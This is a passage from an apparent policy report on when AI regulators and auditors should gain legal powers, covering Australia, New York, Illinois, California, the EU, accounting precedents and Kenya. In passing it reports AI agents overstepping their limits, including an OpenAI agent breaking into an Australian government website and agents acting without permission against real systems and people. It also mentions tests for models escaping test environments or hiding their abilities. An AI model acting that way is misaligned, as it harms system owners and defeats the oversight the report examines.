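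This is still better than creating the board in May 2027, provided the government uses the eighteen months to appoint members and hire staff. If the board needs another six months after that to prepare, the enforcement gap will be six months.

### The case for early powers

A regulator that can demand information before it writes rules is more likely to write rules that work. If officials want developers to test whether a model can escape from its test environment, they need to know which tests developers already run, how long the tests take and how often they miss a problem. A developer with good results will happily explain its methods, but one with poor results may prefer not to answer. If officials hear only from volunteers, they may write a rule that suits careful companies without accounting for what the others do.

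Powers should also help with recruitment, though the evidence is mostly indirect. An engineer considering leaving a frontier developer for a public salary will want to know what she could do in the new job. A shadow body can promise her only that a bill is coming. The Digital Markets Unit's first recruits waited almost four years for statutory powers.

Early powers also make it easier for a regulator to act on the first day. Ofcom could begin enforcement at once because it already had staff, procedures and some knowledge of the companies. The CMA was in the same position in January 2025, even though its new powers had not come early. Time to prepare matters most, and a power to demand information makes that time more productive.

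### The risks of early powers

If a regulator can punish a company before anyone has written the rules, its officials have to invent the standard themselves. The legislature has then left them a decision it was supposed to make, and the company learns what the law requires only when it receives an order. The American export control letter of June 2026 put Anthropic in this position. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original text of the state's AI safety law would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

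Some vagueness is deliberate, because frontier AI changes faster than parliaments can amend a law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible British regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. The Tony Blair Institute, in a joint paper with experts from industry, universities and civil society, also wants Parliament to leave thresholds and testing methods to expert bodies. The paper's contributors disagreed about whether Britain needed a new regulator soon, and one option was to give ministers interim powers. That would be quick, but a minister is more open to political pressure than an independent regulator and would have even fewer standards to follow.

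Vague powers are also more likely to be challenged in court. American courts require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it makes rules. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935, and it rejected a challenge to a telecoms subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), so a federal AI law with a clear purpose would probably survive. A badly drafted power to demand information is open to a more ordinary objection, that a request falls outside the power's purpose. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for what it needs to check compliance, but there is no compliance to check before the duties begin, so starting that power earlier would have achieved little. The Online Safety Act avoids this problem because it also lets Ofcom demand information to prepare codes and guidance.

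Early preparation costs money before the public gets much in return. Ofcom spent tens of millions of pounds before platforms' main duties took effect, although the act allows it to recover its initial costs from the platforms later. Early spending may also go on the wrong thing. For example, a team that learns to test chatbots in 2026 may have to enforce rules about autonomous agents in 2028.

The companies that a regulator consults first may influence its thinking for years. This is hard to avoid in frontier AI, because only a few companies build the models and they have most of the expertise. If a regulator spends its first year learning from OpenAI, it may come to see OpenAI's testing methods as normal, and a smaller developer that tests differently will then have to justify its method. Compulsory information requests reduce this risk a little, because the regulator can put the same questions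 to every developer. Publishing the questions and paying for advice from scientists who do not work for developers would also help.

### Which powers can safely come early

Whether a power can begin before the rules depends mostly on whether officials need detailed rules to use it fairly, and on whether a court can undo the damage if they misuse it. A body can hire staff, consult the public and accept information given voluntarily as soon as it has money and permission to spend it.

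A regulator's power to demand information can start as soon as the law passes, if the law lists writing rules as one of the purposes the power serves. Officials should have to explain why they need each item, keep trade secrets confidential and give the company a way to challenge an excessive request. The penalty for refusing must start on the same day, because otherwise a company can refuse without being punished. Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests, and did not have to prove that the site had broken any safety rule.

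The power to make rules should also take effect before the duties that depend on those rules. Procedures for appeals and for protecting secrets should be in place before those duties too, since a regulator can't safely collect unreleased model weights until it has somewhere secure to keep them.

Compulsory testing needs more caution. Testing a model that is already on sale mostly takes up some of the developer's staff time, so it could begin early with a limited number of tests. Access to an unreleased model can expose the company's most valuable secret, and a court can't undo the disclosure. The power to demand that access should wait until the regulator has a secure laboratory and rules about who may enter it.

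A regulator should not be able to impose fines for unsafe conduct or order a model's withdrawal before the duties it would be enforcing take effect. An emergency power might be an exception, but it would need a short time limit and court review, as would emergency use of export controls. The law would also have to describe the danger that justifies an emergency order, which would give officials a basic standard to apply.

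### Australia's proposed regulator

On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes health statistics, and the company did not tell the government until September. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure, publish their safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation. There is no draft law yet, no threshold for which companies it would cover, and no commencement date. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the regulator will be part of bills the government is still writing.

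Australia can therefore still choose any of the four orders. Its AI Safety Institute, which already exists inside the industry department, would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute could start by testing models that developers offer voluntarily, and could train some of the regulator's future staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the skilled people are in the government's plan, and ministers can begin answering that without waiting for the bill.

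The regulator should be able to demand information as soon as Parliament passes the law. Australian law already lets ministers make appointments and rules between an act's passage and its commencement, so that both take effect when the act does. The duty to report break-ins could start almost as soon, because a company hardly needs a technical standard to recognise that its agent has broken into a government website. The government also wants reports of "misaligned behavior", according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Developers would need a definition of that term, because a model might disobey them in small ways many times a day.

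Piper Alderman notes that the announcement did not mention limits on how the government may use what companies report. Developers may therefore disclose as little as they can in early reports, especially since the government has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for serious breaches. The bill should define the limits on use before the first report is due.

The duties to manage serious risks and secure models should wait for the standards that explain them. Suppose the regulator received its powers on 1 July 2027 and needed nine months to become ready. If those duties began on 1 January 2028, the regulator would be unable to enforce them for the first three months. The government could close this gap by moving the duties to April or by hiring three months earlier. A longer wait would be harder to justify, because models may change considerably in that time.

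Australia's experience supports building on an established body where possible. The country has had an online safety regulator, now called the eSafety Commissioner, since 2015. When Parliament voted in late 2024 to ban children under 16 from holding social media accounts, the commissioner had a year to prepare for the new task and already had staff. Given the same year, a new AI regulator would also have to find an office and write a privacy policy, which is an argument for starting it as a unit inside an older regulator.

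### New York's office

New York chose to start its regulator's powers and developers' duties together. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original would have applied 90 days after it became law, but the amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

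An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive these reports. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January gives the office power to make rules and requires large developers to share the cost of running the system. Both provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, as do the duties. Many New York laws include a sentence that lets an agency make the necessary rules before the law takes effect, but the printed bill does not.

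The state has nevertheless done much of what a shadow body can do. Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director. Department staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already preparing for the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. In November the office opened a registration website, and the state attorney general, who can sue developers for breaches, announced her own AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

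An oversight body can use registration to prepare without early powers. The printed bill does not require developers to register in November, but from 1 January a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. A sensible company will therefore register early, which gives the office a list of names and contacts before it can penalise anybody.

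Because powers and duties both start on 1 January, the enforcement gap will last as long as the office still needs after that date to get ready. The gap should be close to zero for registration. Incident reports could arrive in the first week, so the office needs someone able to read them by then. It has longer to prepare for the summaries of internal risks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the department wants these within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so if the first period is January to March, they are due at the end of April.

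Judging whether a developer follows its own framework will probably take longest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, but she would need evidence of what happened inside the company. The printed bill gives the office no general power to test a model or inspect a developer's files, although the office may write rules that require additional reports. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks and evaluate advanced systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre will presumably need developers' consent to examine anything they have not released.

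New York would have gained something from letting the office demand information and make rules as soon as Hochul signed the amendment in March. The office could have spent nine months asking developers how they count incidents and what their internal tests measure, then written a rule explaining what a useful quarterly summary contains. The loss is smaller than it would have been a few years ago, because California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and Gilman's staff can read those. But the frameworks only describe what companies intend to do. The staff will have to wait for the first reports, and perhaps for a rule they cannot issue before January, to find out what companies actually do.

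## Should AI auditors have legal standing before audits are compulsory?

New York's office will see little of what happens inside a developer, and some governments want private auditors to look instead. An auditor is an outside person or firm that checks whether a company does what it has promised or what a law requires. Three American states have frontier AI laws, but only Illinois requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028, but Illinois will not have approved auditors. California's governor signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors and provide for their approval, but the laws do not require any developer to hire one.

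### What legal standing consists of

"Standing" here means an auditor's whole legal position, which is broader than the usual legal sense of a right to bring a case. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and hires an auditor to confirm that it runs the tests.

Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that an auditor is competent. Without it, readers of her report have only her word and the developer's that she is. A right of access lets her insist on the original test records when the developer offers a summary. Confidentiality rules oblige her to keep the developer's secrets and should protect her notes from freedom of information requests.

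Liability rules determine whether a developer can sue an auditor over a damaging report, and whether an injured customer can sue her over a careless one. She also needs protection from retaliation by the developer and by her own firm, which may want to keep the client. A regulator or court may also have a duty to consider her findings. If nobody has that duty, the developer can ignore her report.

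An AI auditor without legal standing depends on the developer for fees, documents and future contracts. Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron show the risk of such dependence. In 2000 the firm earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

American securities law gives accountants a stronger position than AI auditors have. Since 1995, an accountant who finds a serious illegal act during an audit has had to tell the company's board if managers will not correct it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission if the board does not notify the Commission itself. Private parties cannot sue her over what she reports to the Commission. An AI auditor who made a similar discovery would first have to check whether her confidentiality agreement let her tell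 anyone.

### What access do outside evaluators get now?

In 2026 an outside evaluator's access still depends mostly on the developer's consent. This applies to both the British institute and the evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access.

A private evaluator may also have to give up some control over its report. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked under a confidentiality agreement when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report, a condition it had not accepted for its other reports. Some review was reasonable because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, but readers cannot tell what a company would have allowed if the findings had been worse.

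Much of what the public knows about dangerous AI behaviour in tests comes from the people who ran the tests. Schwab and colleagues point to three accounts, all from July 2026, of agents acting without permission against real systems and people. The British institute wrote one, and two developers wrote the others about their own models. None of the three had to let an independent auditor check its account.

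Some developers have accepted firmer terms in Europe. Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories should use independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. After release, they should give some evaluators free access for research and should not retaliate against them for testing in good faith. The exception for missing evaluators is realistic, but a developer could use it to avoid outside evaluation by not looking very hard.

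### Illinois requires audits but approves no auditors

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Illinois General Assembly passed as SB 315, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its audit duty applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

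The developer chooses the auditor without needing a state agency's approval. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the act names nobody to check beforehand that they are met. An auditor who wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

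The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy. Those standards cover how to plan an audit and gather evidence, but not how to judge whether a developer has tested properly for loss of control. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Column*, complain that the act requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Their complaint is fair, although the first audit teams could pair an accountant to trace the records with an engineer to explain them.

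The Illinois act gives auditors stronger access rights than anything in California. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may stop her from taking notes or copies, which protects secrets but will slow her down. The act does not mention access to the model itself, so to get it she might have to argue that she needs to repeat a test to know whether the developer ran it properly.

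The auditor's signed report must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either office asks for the report, it still gets a redacted version. The developer must explain the redactions as far as secrecy permits and keep the unredacted original, which the attorney general could probably obtain in a lawsuit. Until then, a private auditor may know about a danger that the state is unaware of.

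The act protects a developer's safety staff when they report dangers to the authorities, but it has no equivalent clause for the auditor's staff. It also doesn't override a confidentiality agreement if the auditor discovers something urgent.

A bad audit result carries no penalty itself, but a developer that fails to follow its framework or to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A report that lists specific departures from the framework would help the attorney general build a case. The developer could reduce this risk by promising less in its framework, since the auditor checks compliance and has no duty to say whether the framework is demanding enough.

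Large developers must register first. From 1 January 2027 they must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs, so officials will know a year ahead which developers to expect reports from. The framework and audit requirements then take effect on the same day. Auditors will have material to work from at the start, because large developers already publish similar frameworks under California's law.

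### California approves auditors but requires no audits

SB 813 creates an official title for auditors, "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for granting the title and the procedure for revoking it. The agency will consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ enough technical experts and remain independent of the companies they assess. An organization that receives the title must report on its methods each year, starting no sooner than 12 months after receiving it.

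Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organizations. The text gives them no right of access to a developer that does hire them, so what they see will depend on the contract. It also sets no date for the first designation, so the agency could meet the 2028 deadline by completing its criteria without approving any auditor.

SB 813 gives an audit one possible legal effect. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a developer's AI agent deleted a hospital's records, for example, the developer could tell the jury that it had paid for a recognised audit, and the jury could decide how much that mattered. The clause mentions that the audit was performed but not what it found, though the hospital's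 lawyers would surely ask to see the report.

An early version went much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have appointed private bodies to certify models, and certified developers would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume they had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have made certification valuable and brought certifiers many customers. But the legislature was right to drop the presumption, because developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier, and nobody yet knew how to tell a strict certifier from a lax one.

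It also dropped a proposed state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. Under the final law, an existing agency will instead identify and consider standards that others have published. This smaller role was evidently easier to support. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the state Senate passed the version with a commission 31 to 7 in January, and that no senator voted against the final text in August.

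From 1 January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit to be registered with the same agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that an earlier draft included only audits required by state statute. The enacted wording probably also includes a voluntary audit of whether a developer follows the framework that California requires it to publish.

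Registration is much easier to obtain than the title under SB 813. An auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its methods. Nobody tests its competence before it is listed, and the registry must state that a listing is not an endorsement. The main benefit is the rules that registered auditors must follow. They cannot audit work that they designed or carried out, and cannot assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the developer in the previous 12 months. An individual auditor cannot negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit but can accept one the day after it ends, because lawmakers removed a proposed 12-month ban.

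The auditor must also report any important gaps in the evidence or access she received. This may be useful because the report will then show when a developer has withheld its test records. AB 1405 forbids auditing firms from punishing employees who report breaches to the state, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a difficult auditor. The agency can investigate complaints and remove a firm from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from several requirements, which may give large accountancy firms an early advantage.

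| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | Anyone; designated organizations have an official title | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | Independent experts, on the Commission's behalf |
| Who approves them | Nobody; the developer chooses | Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers them but does not test competence | The Commission appoints them |
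| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows | The model, through an interface or source code |
| What a result changes | Nothing directly; it may support a penalty case | A court may consider that an audit took place | Nothing | It can lead to an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| Order | Registration of developers in 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Criteria by 2028; no audit duty | Registry and ban on unregistered auditors in 2029; no audit duty | Developers' duties from 2025; evaluations from August 2026 |

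### Why the EU's experts have a stronger position

The outside experts in the EU column get their legal standing from the Commission, which sends them, and a developer that refuses them access risks a fine. They must be independent of AI model providers. They don't need to please the developer to get their next assignment, though they may want to please the Commission.

The arrangement is expensive for the public, because the Commission has to find and pay the experts. It will probably use them for a few worrying models, whereas every large developer in Illinois must pay for an audit every year. An annual audit may find an ordinary failure, such as a skipped test, that would never have prompted the Commission to send an expert.

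The EU's Digital Services Act also requires yearly audits. The largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit and give the auditor access to data and premises. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the recommendations or why it will not. No American state requires this of an AI developer. Illinois could add such a duty without having to specify how to test a model.

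### Accounting built the supervisor first

The best precedent for setting up the supervisor first is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies on American stock markets. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 30 July 2002, after Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom failed. Until then, the accounting profession had largely supervised itself.

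The Securities and Exchange Commission had 270 days to decide whether the new board was ready. According to the text on GovInfo, the board's members were to prepare for this decision by hiring staff, proposing rules and adopting initial auditing standards. Registration became compulsory 180 days after the decision, as OpenJurist's *15 USC 7212* shows, and unregistered firms could no longer audit listed companies. On 25 April 2003, one day before the deadline, the commission announced that the board was ready, and registration became compulsory for American firms that October.

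Linking the two dates was clever because if the commission had needed three more months to certify the board, the registration duty would also have started three months later. Illinois, by contrast, has fixed its date, so audits become compulsory in January 2028 even if no competent auditor is available by then.

The board met its deadline despite a bad start. In October 2002 the commission voted three to two to appoint William Webster, a former director of the FBI and CIA, as the first chairman. It then emerged that Webster had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud, and that the commission's chairman, Harvey Pitt, had not told his colleagues about this. Both men announced their resignations in November. The board still had an acting chairman when the commission declared it ready, and William McDonough, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, did not take over until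 June 2003. The remaining members could do the work because the act gave the board's powers to its members jointly.

A small Nevada accounting firm, which the board had criticised after an inspection, later joined a campaign group in arguing that the board was unconstitutional. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court agreed in part, by five votes to four. The commission could dismiss board members only for good cause, and the president was understood to need good cause to dismiss the commissioners. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control, so it removed the members' protection and let the board continue. Anyone who designs a federal supervisor for AI auditors should therefore be careful about making it too independent of the president.

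The board has two limitations as a model for AI. Congress had required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, so there were already thousands of experienced auditors, and they had to register. A supervisor of voluntary AI audits might register only a few. The board could also adopt the profession's existing standards as its first rules, which it did in April 2003, and improve them later, but AI auditors have no comparable body of standards.

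Besides creating a supervisor, Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, barred auditors from selling many kinds of advice to the companies they audited, and made the lead partner on an audit step down after five years. A state could adopt all of these rules for AI before anyone agrees how to measure a model's dangers. The White House accord already promises an outside auditor and a board committee, but nothing requires the committee to choose the auditor.

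### New York City made audits compulsory first

New York City took the opposite course with Local Law 144, which made audits compulsory without licensing auditors, though the city sets some rules on their independence. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates they use it, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Enforcement began in July 2023.

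This subject had an agreed method, unlike frontier AI. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software passes 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the women's ratio is 0.75. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, unless the result exposes the employer to a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

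Few employers published an audit. Gerchick and co-authors (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report suggested that almost all of those companies use hiring software. Some employers may have lawfully published nothing, since the rules cover only software that plays a decisive part in a decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research* objects that companies are essentially left to judge for themselves whether their software does.

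The city's consumer department did little to check them. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had reportedly received only two complaints in those two years. One obvious reason, according to the comptroller's press notice, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), is that applicants often do not know that software has screened them.

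The law failed mainly because nobody knew which employers it covered and the department hardly looked for violations. The order of events was at most part of the cause. A licensed auditor can do nothing about an employer that never contacts her, and the department would have missed the same 16 violations even if every auditor in the city had held a certificate.

Illinois has avoided the first of these problems. Its law covers only a few large companies, which must register, and the state will publish a list of them, so officials can tell when a report is missing. But they may struggle to tell when a report is bad, and rules about auditors would help with that more than they would have in New York City.

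### Could the state approve auditors too early?

An official title implies to the public that an auditor knows how to assess a model, which is misleading if nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A minister might relax because an approved firm has examined a model, even though the firm's tests could not have found the danger. Approval can also keep early methods in use after better ones appear, since firms that have paid for staff and equipment will defend the tests they already run. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, who have the relevant knowledge but would also benefit from an easy test.

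This objection applies much more strongly to some audits than others. An auditor can read records and interview people to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, recorded the failures and told the right manager before release. Other industries have well-developed methods for this work. Judging whether the tests would reveal a model that hides its abilities would require methods that researchers still dispute. Illinois mostly asks for the first kind of work, so its auditors could obtain legal standing now without claiming more knowledge than they have.

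Waiting also has drawbacks. If Illinois developers choose their auditors in 2028 without any public standard, the firms that win those contracts will define the profession, even if they won on price or a reputation for being tactful with clients. A young engineering firm also has little reason to spend two years training auditors without some assurance that anyone will recognise the qualification.

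The parts of legal standing can therefore take effect at different times. Rules on conflicts of interest, protection for auditors who report dangers, and safeguards for trade secrets require no agreement about testing methods, and would be useful for the voluntary audits that developers already buy. A right of access matters most once audits are compulsory, because a developer that dislikes the terms of a voluntary audit can cancel it.

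Approval of an auditor's competence could at first be provisional, limited to compliance checks and expiring after perhaps two years. The agency could then compare several auditors' reports on the same developer to see whether they found the same problems. Any rule that makes a court presume a developer was careful should wait for such evidence.

On this view, California has its dates in the wrong order. Its agency must decide by 2028 what qualifies someone as an expert in AI risk, a question on which experts disagree. The registry opens a year later, though it requires little more than a website, a fee and some conflict-of-interest rules. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have opened it in January 2027. The state would then have had a year to learn who was selling audits before it had to judge any of them, and Illinois developers would have had a list to choose from.

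## What do weak-capacity states show about bodies set up without law, leaders or staff?

Illinois will require audits before anyone has approved an auditor. Governments in weak-capacity states, which often cannot carry out the laws they pass, have similarly set up entire institutions before those institutions could do their work. Development researchers have studied the results for years, and their best-known explanation is isomorphic mimicry, copying the outward form of a working institution without its ability to function.

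Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock developed the idea in papers from 2010 onwards and in their book *Building State Capability* (2017). The name comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake may have the colours of a venomous one, so predators leave it alone. A new anti-corruption commission can help a government in a similar way. A lender in Washington can check in an afternoon whether the commission exists and whether its law follows international practice, but would need months to learn whether it ever investigates anyone important. If the loan depends only on the commission's existence and its law, the government has little reason to spend money or political favours on real investigations.

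The book draws on an experiment by Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014), who posted ten letters to non-existent businesses in each of 159 countries. International postal rules require every country to return such letters within about a month. Only about 60 percent came back, after more than six months on average. Some countries returned all ten letters and others returned none. Andrews found a similar pattern in the budget systems of 31 African countries, where governments drew up budgets better than they carried them out and practice lagged behind the laws.

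The three researchers also argue that a government can break a new body by giving it too much to do too early, which they call premature load bearing. Suppose a new inspectorate has ten inspectors and a legal duty to visit 5,000 factories a year. They cannot manage this, so they sign forms for factories they have never seen, and a few discover that owners will pay for a signature. Within some years this is normal practice, and the next twenty recruits learn it from the first ten. Extra money then mostly produces more signed forms. If the inspectorate had started with only the 200 most dangerous factories, its staff might have learned to carry out proper inspections.

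Isomorphic mimicry is easier to diagnose afterwards than in advance, because every new regulator looks rather hollow in its first year, even if its government is serious about building it. Capacity also differs a great deal between agencies in the same country. In the 2000s, Nigeria's food and drug agency became known for destroying counterfeit medicines and closing drug markets, while many other Nigerian agencies achieved little. Political scientists call such exceptions "pockets of effectiveness", and they are a good reason to look at particular bodies rather than national averages.

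### Are developing countries writing AI laws they cannot enforce?

In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI. Both were civil servants in Bangladesh before going to study AI at the University of Melbourne. Bangladesh's AI policy of early 2026 proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of a court's powers, but the government's main databases cannot exchange information. Chowdhury and Das expect one proposed body, a data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of whom know nothing about machine learning.

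They also report that Ghana and Rwanda each promised a Responsible AI Office that has not opened, and that Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an ethics council that still does not exist. They add that even the EU was late in naming its national authorities.

Chowdhury and Das's evidence shows that Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia announced oversight bodies without enabling legislation, which is a slightly different complaint from the one in their paper's title. The four countries' documents are policies and strategies, which impose no legal duties on companies, and nobody can yet say how well these governments would have enforced a law. The length of the delays is also uncertain, because Chowdhury and Das date Rwanda's policy to April 2023 and Ghana's strategy to October 2023, whereas Kimumwe, writing for the African digital rights group CIPESA, dates them to 2019 and October 2022.

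Rwanda's plan would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years, and the government had raised $1.2 million "as of 2023", less than 2 percent of the total. But if the policy dates from April 2023, this figure covers only its first few months.

The article's recommendations are more convincing than some of its examples. Chowdhury and Das want one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before they use AI, databases that work together, and rules for two or three sectors instead of the whole economy. This would reduce the load on a new body, as Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend. They also argue that an unenforced framework does harm because it leads citizens to think they are protected and investors to think there is a regulator. That is probably true of a strategy, but citizens can sometimes go to court under an act of parliament without waiting for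 a regulator.

### Kenya's AI commissioner

Kenya came closer to creating an AI regulator by law. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored a bill that would have set up an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, and it had its first reading on 2 April 2026. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the office could inspect premises and records, summon witnesses, demand information from companies, and impose fines.

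The digest lists sixteen functions, which is a lot of work for an office with no employees. The commissioner would audit AI systems before and after they went on sale, keep a register of risky ones, investigate complaints, run supervised trials for new products, advise 47 county governments and teach the public about AI, including in schools. The office would also have to publish ethical guidelines, and breaking them could be a crime if someone suffered discrimination or harm.

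Most of this would depend on one person, the commissioner, who would hire the staff and sort AI systems into risk categories. Without those categories, nobody could say which systems were illegal. The minister would also have to consult the commissioner before making the detailed regulations. The bill lets the commissioner delegate powers to an existing statutory regulator, which could have relieved the new office, but only once a commissioner was in place.

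The office's independence was also weaker than the bill suggested. The president could dismiss the commissioner for incompetence on a minister's recommendation. The office could accept gifts and donations alongside money from parliament, which creates a possible conflict of interest for a regulator of wealthy companies. The highest fine for an offence was 5 million shillings, roughly $39,000, with up to two years in prison. A fine of that size might ruin a start-up in Nairobi but would be negligible for a frontier developer.

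The ministry responsible for technology was meanwhile consulting on a national AI policy. *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (Orembo, 2026) notes that the bill reached the Senate during these consultations and did not seem to draw on them. An earlier proposal, which followed a petition from Kenya's robotics society, would have created a body to register everyone working in AI, but it did not advance after technology experts objected in 2024. By August 2026, the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM was asking who would be in charge. The ministry's proposed structures might have to work beside Nyamu's commissioner, and the existing data protection office had just published draft guidance on AI.

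None of these bodies had much money for AI work. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 would cost about 152 billion shillings, or 30 billion a year. Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget, which gave the entire technology sector 8.6 billion, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation* reports that the ministry admitted the gap to a National Assembly committee and said it would look for funds from the Treasury and foreign donors. Kihaki's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* connects the missing money to the general election of August 2027, before which members of parliament expect many fabricated videos.

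In October 2026 the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi also describes a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover, neither of which appears in the Senate's digest. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that by 4 December the committee had formally recommended that the Senate not proceed, arguing that AI legislation should wait for a national policy.

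The bill could in theory continue, because the committee's recommendation is not a vote of the Senate. As of its last update in August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Kenya's parliament, listed the bill as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. The ministry planned to send its policy to the cabinet by December 2026 and to start work on a replacement bill in January 2027, about seven months before the election.

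The bill would have given sixteen functions to an office with no budget, so the committee's decision could be seen as a sensible refusal to engage in mimicry, although its reported objections were to the burden on companies and the missing policy. Adopting a policy would not provide staff either. For now, Kenyans harmed by AI have to rely on older laws and on the data protection office, which was itself established in law before it had a leader.

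### Data protection authorities after the first few years

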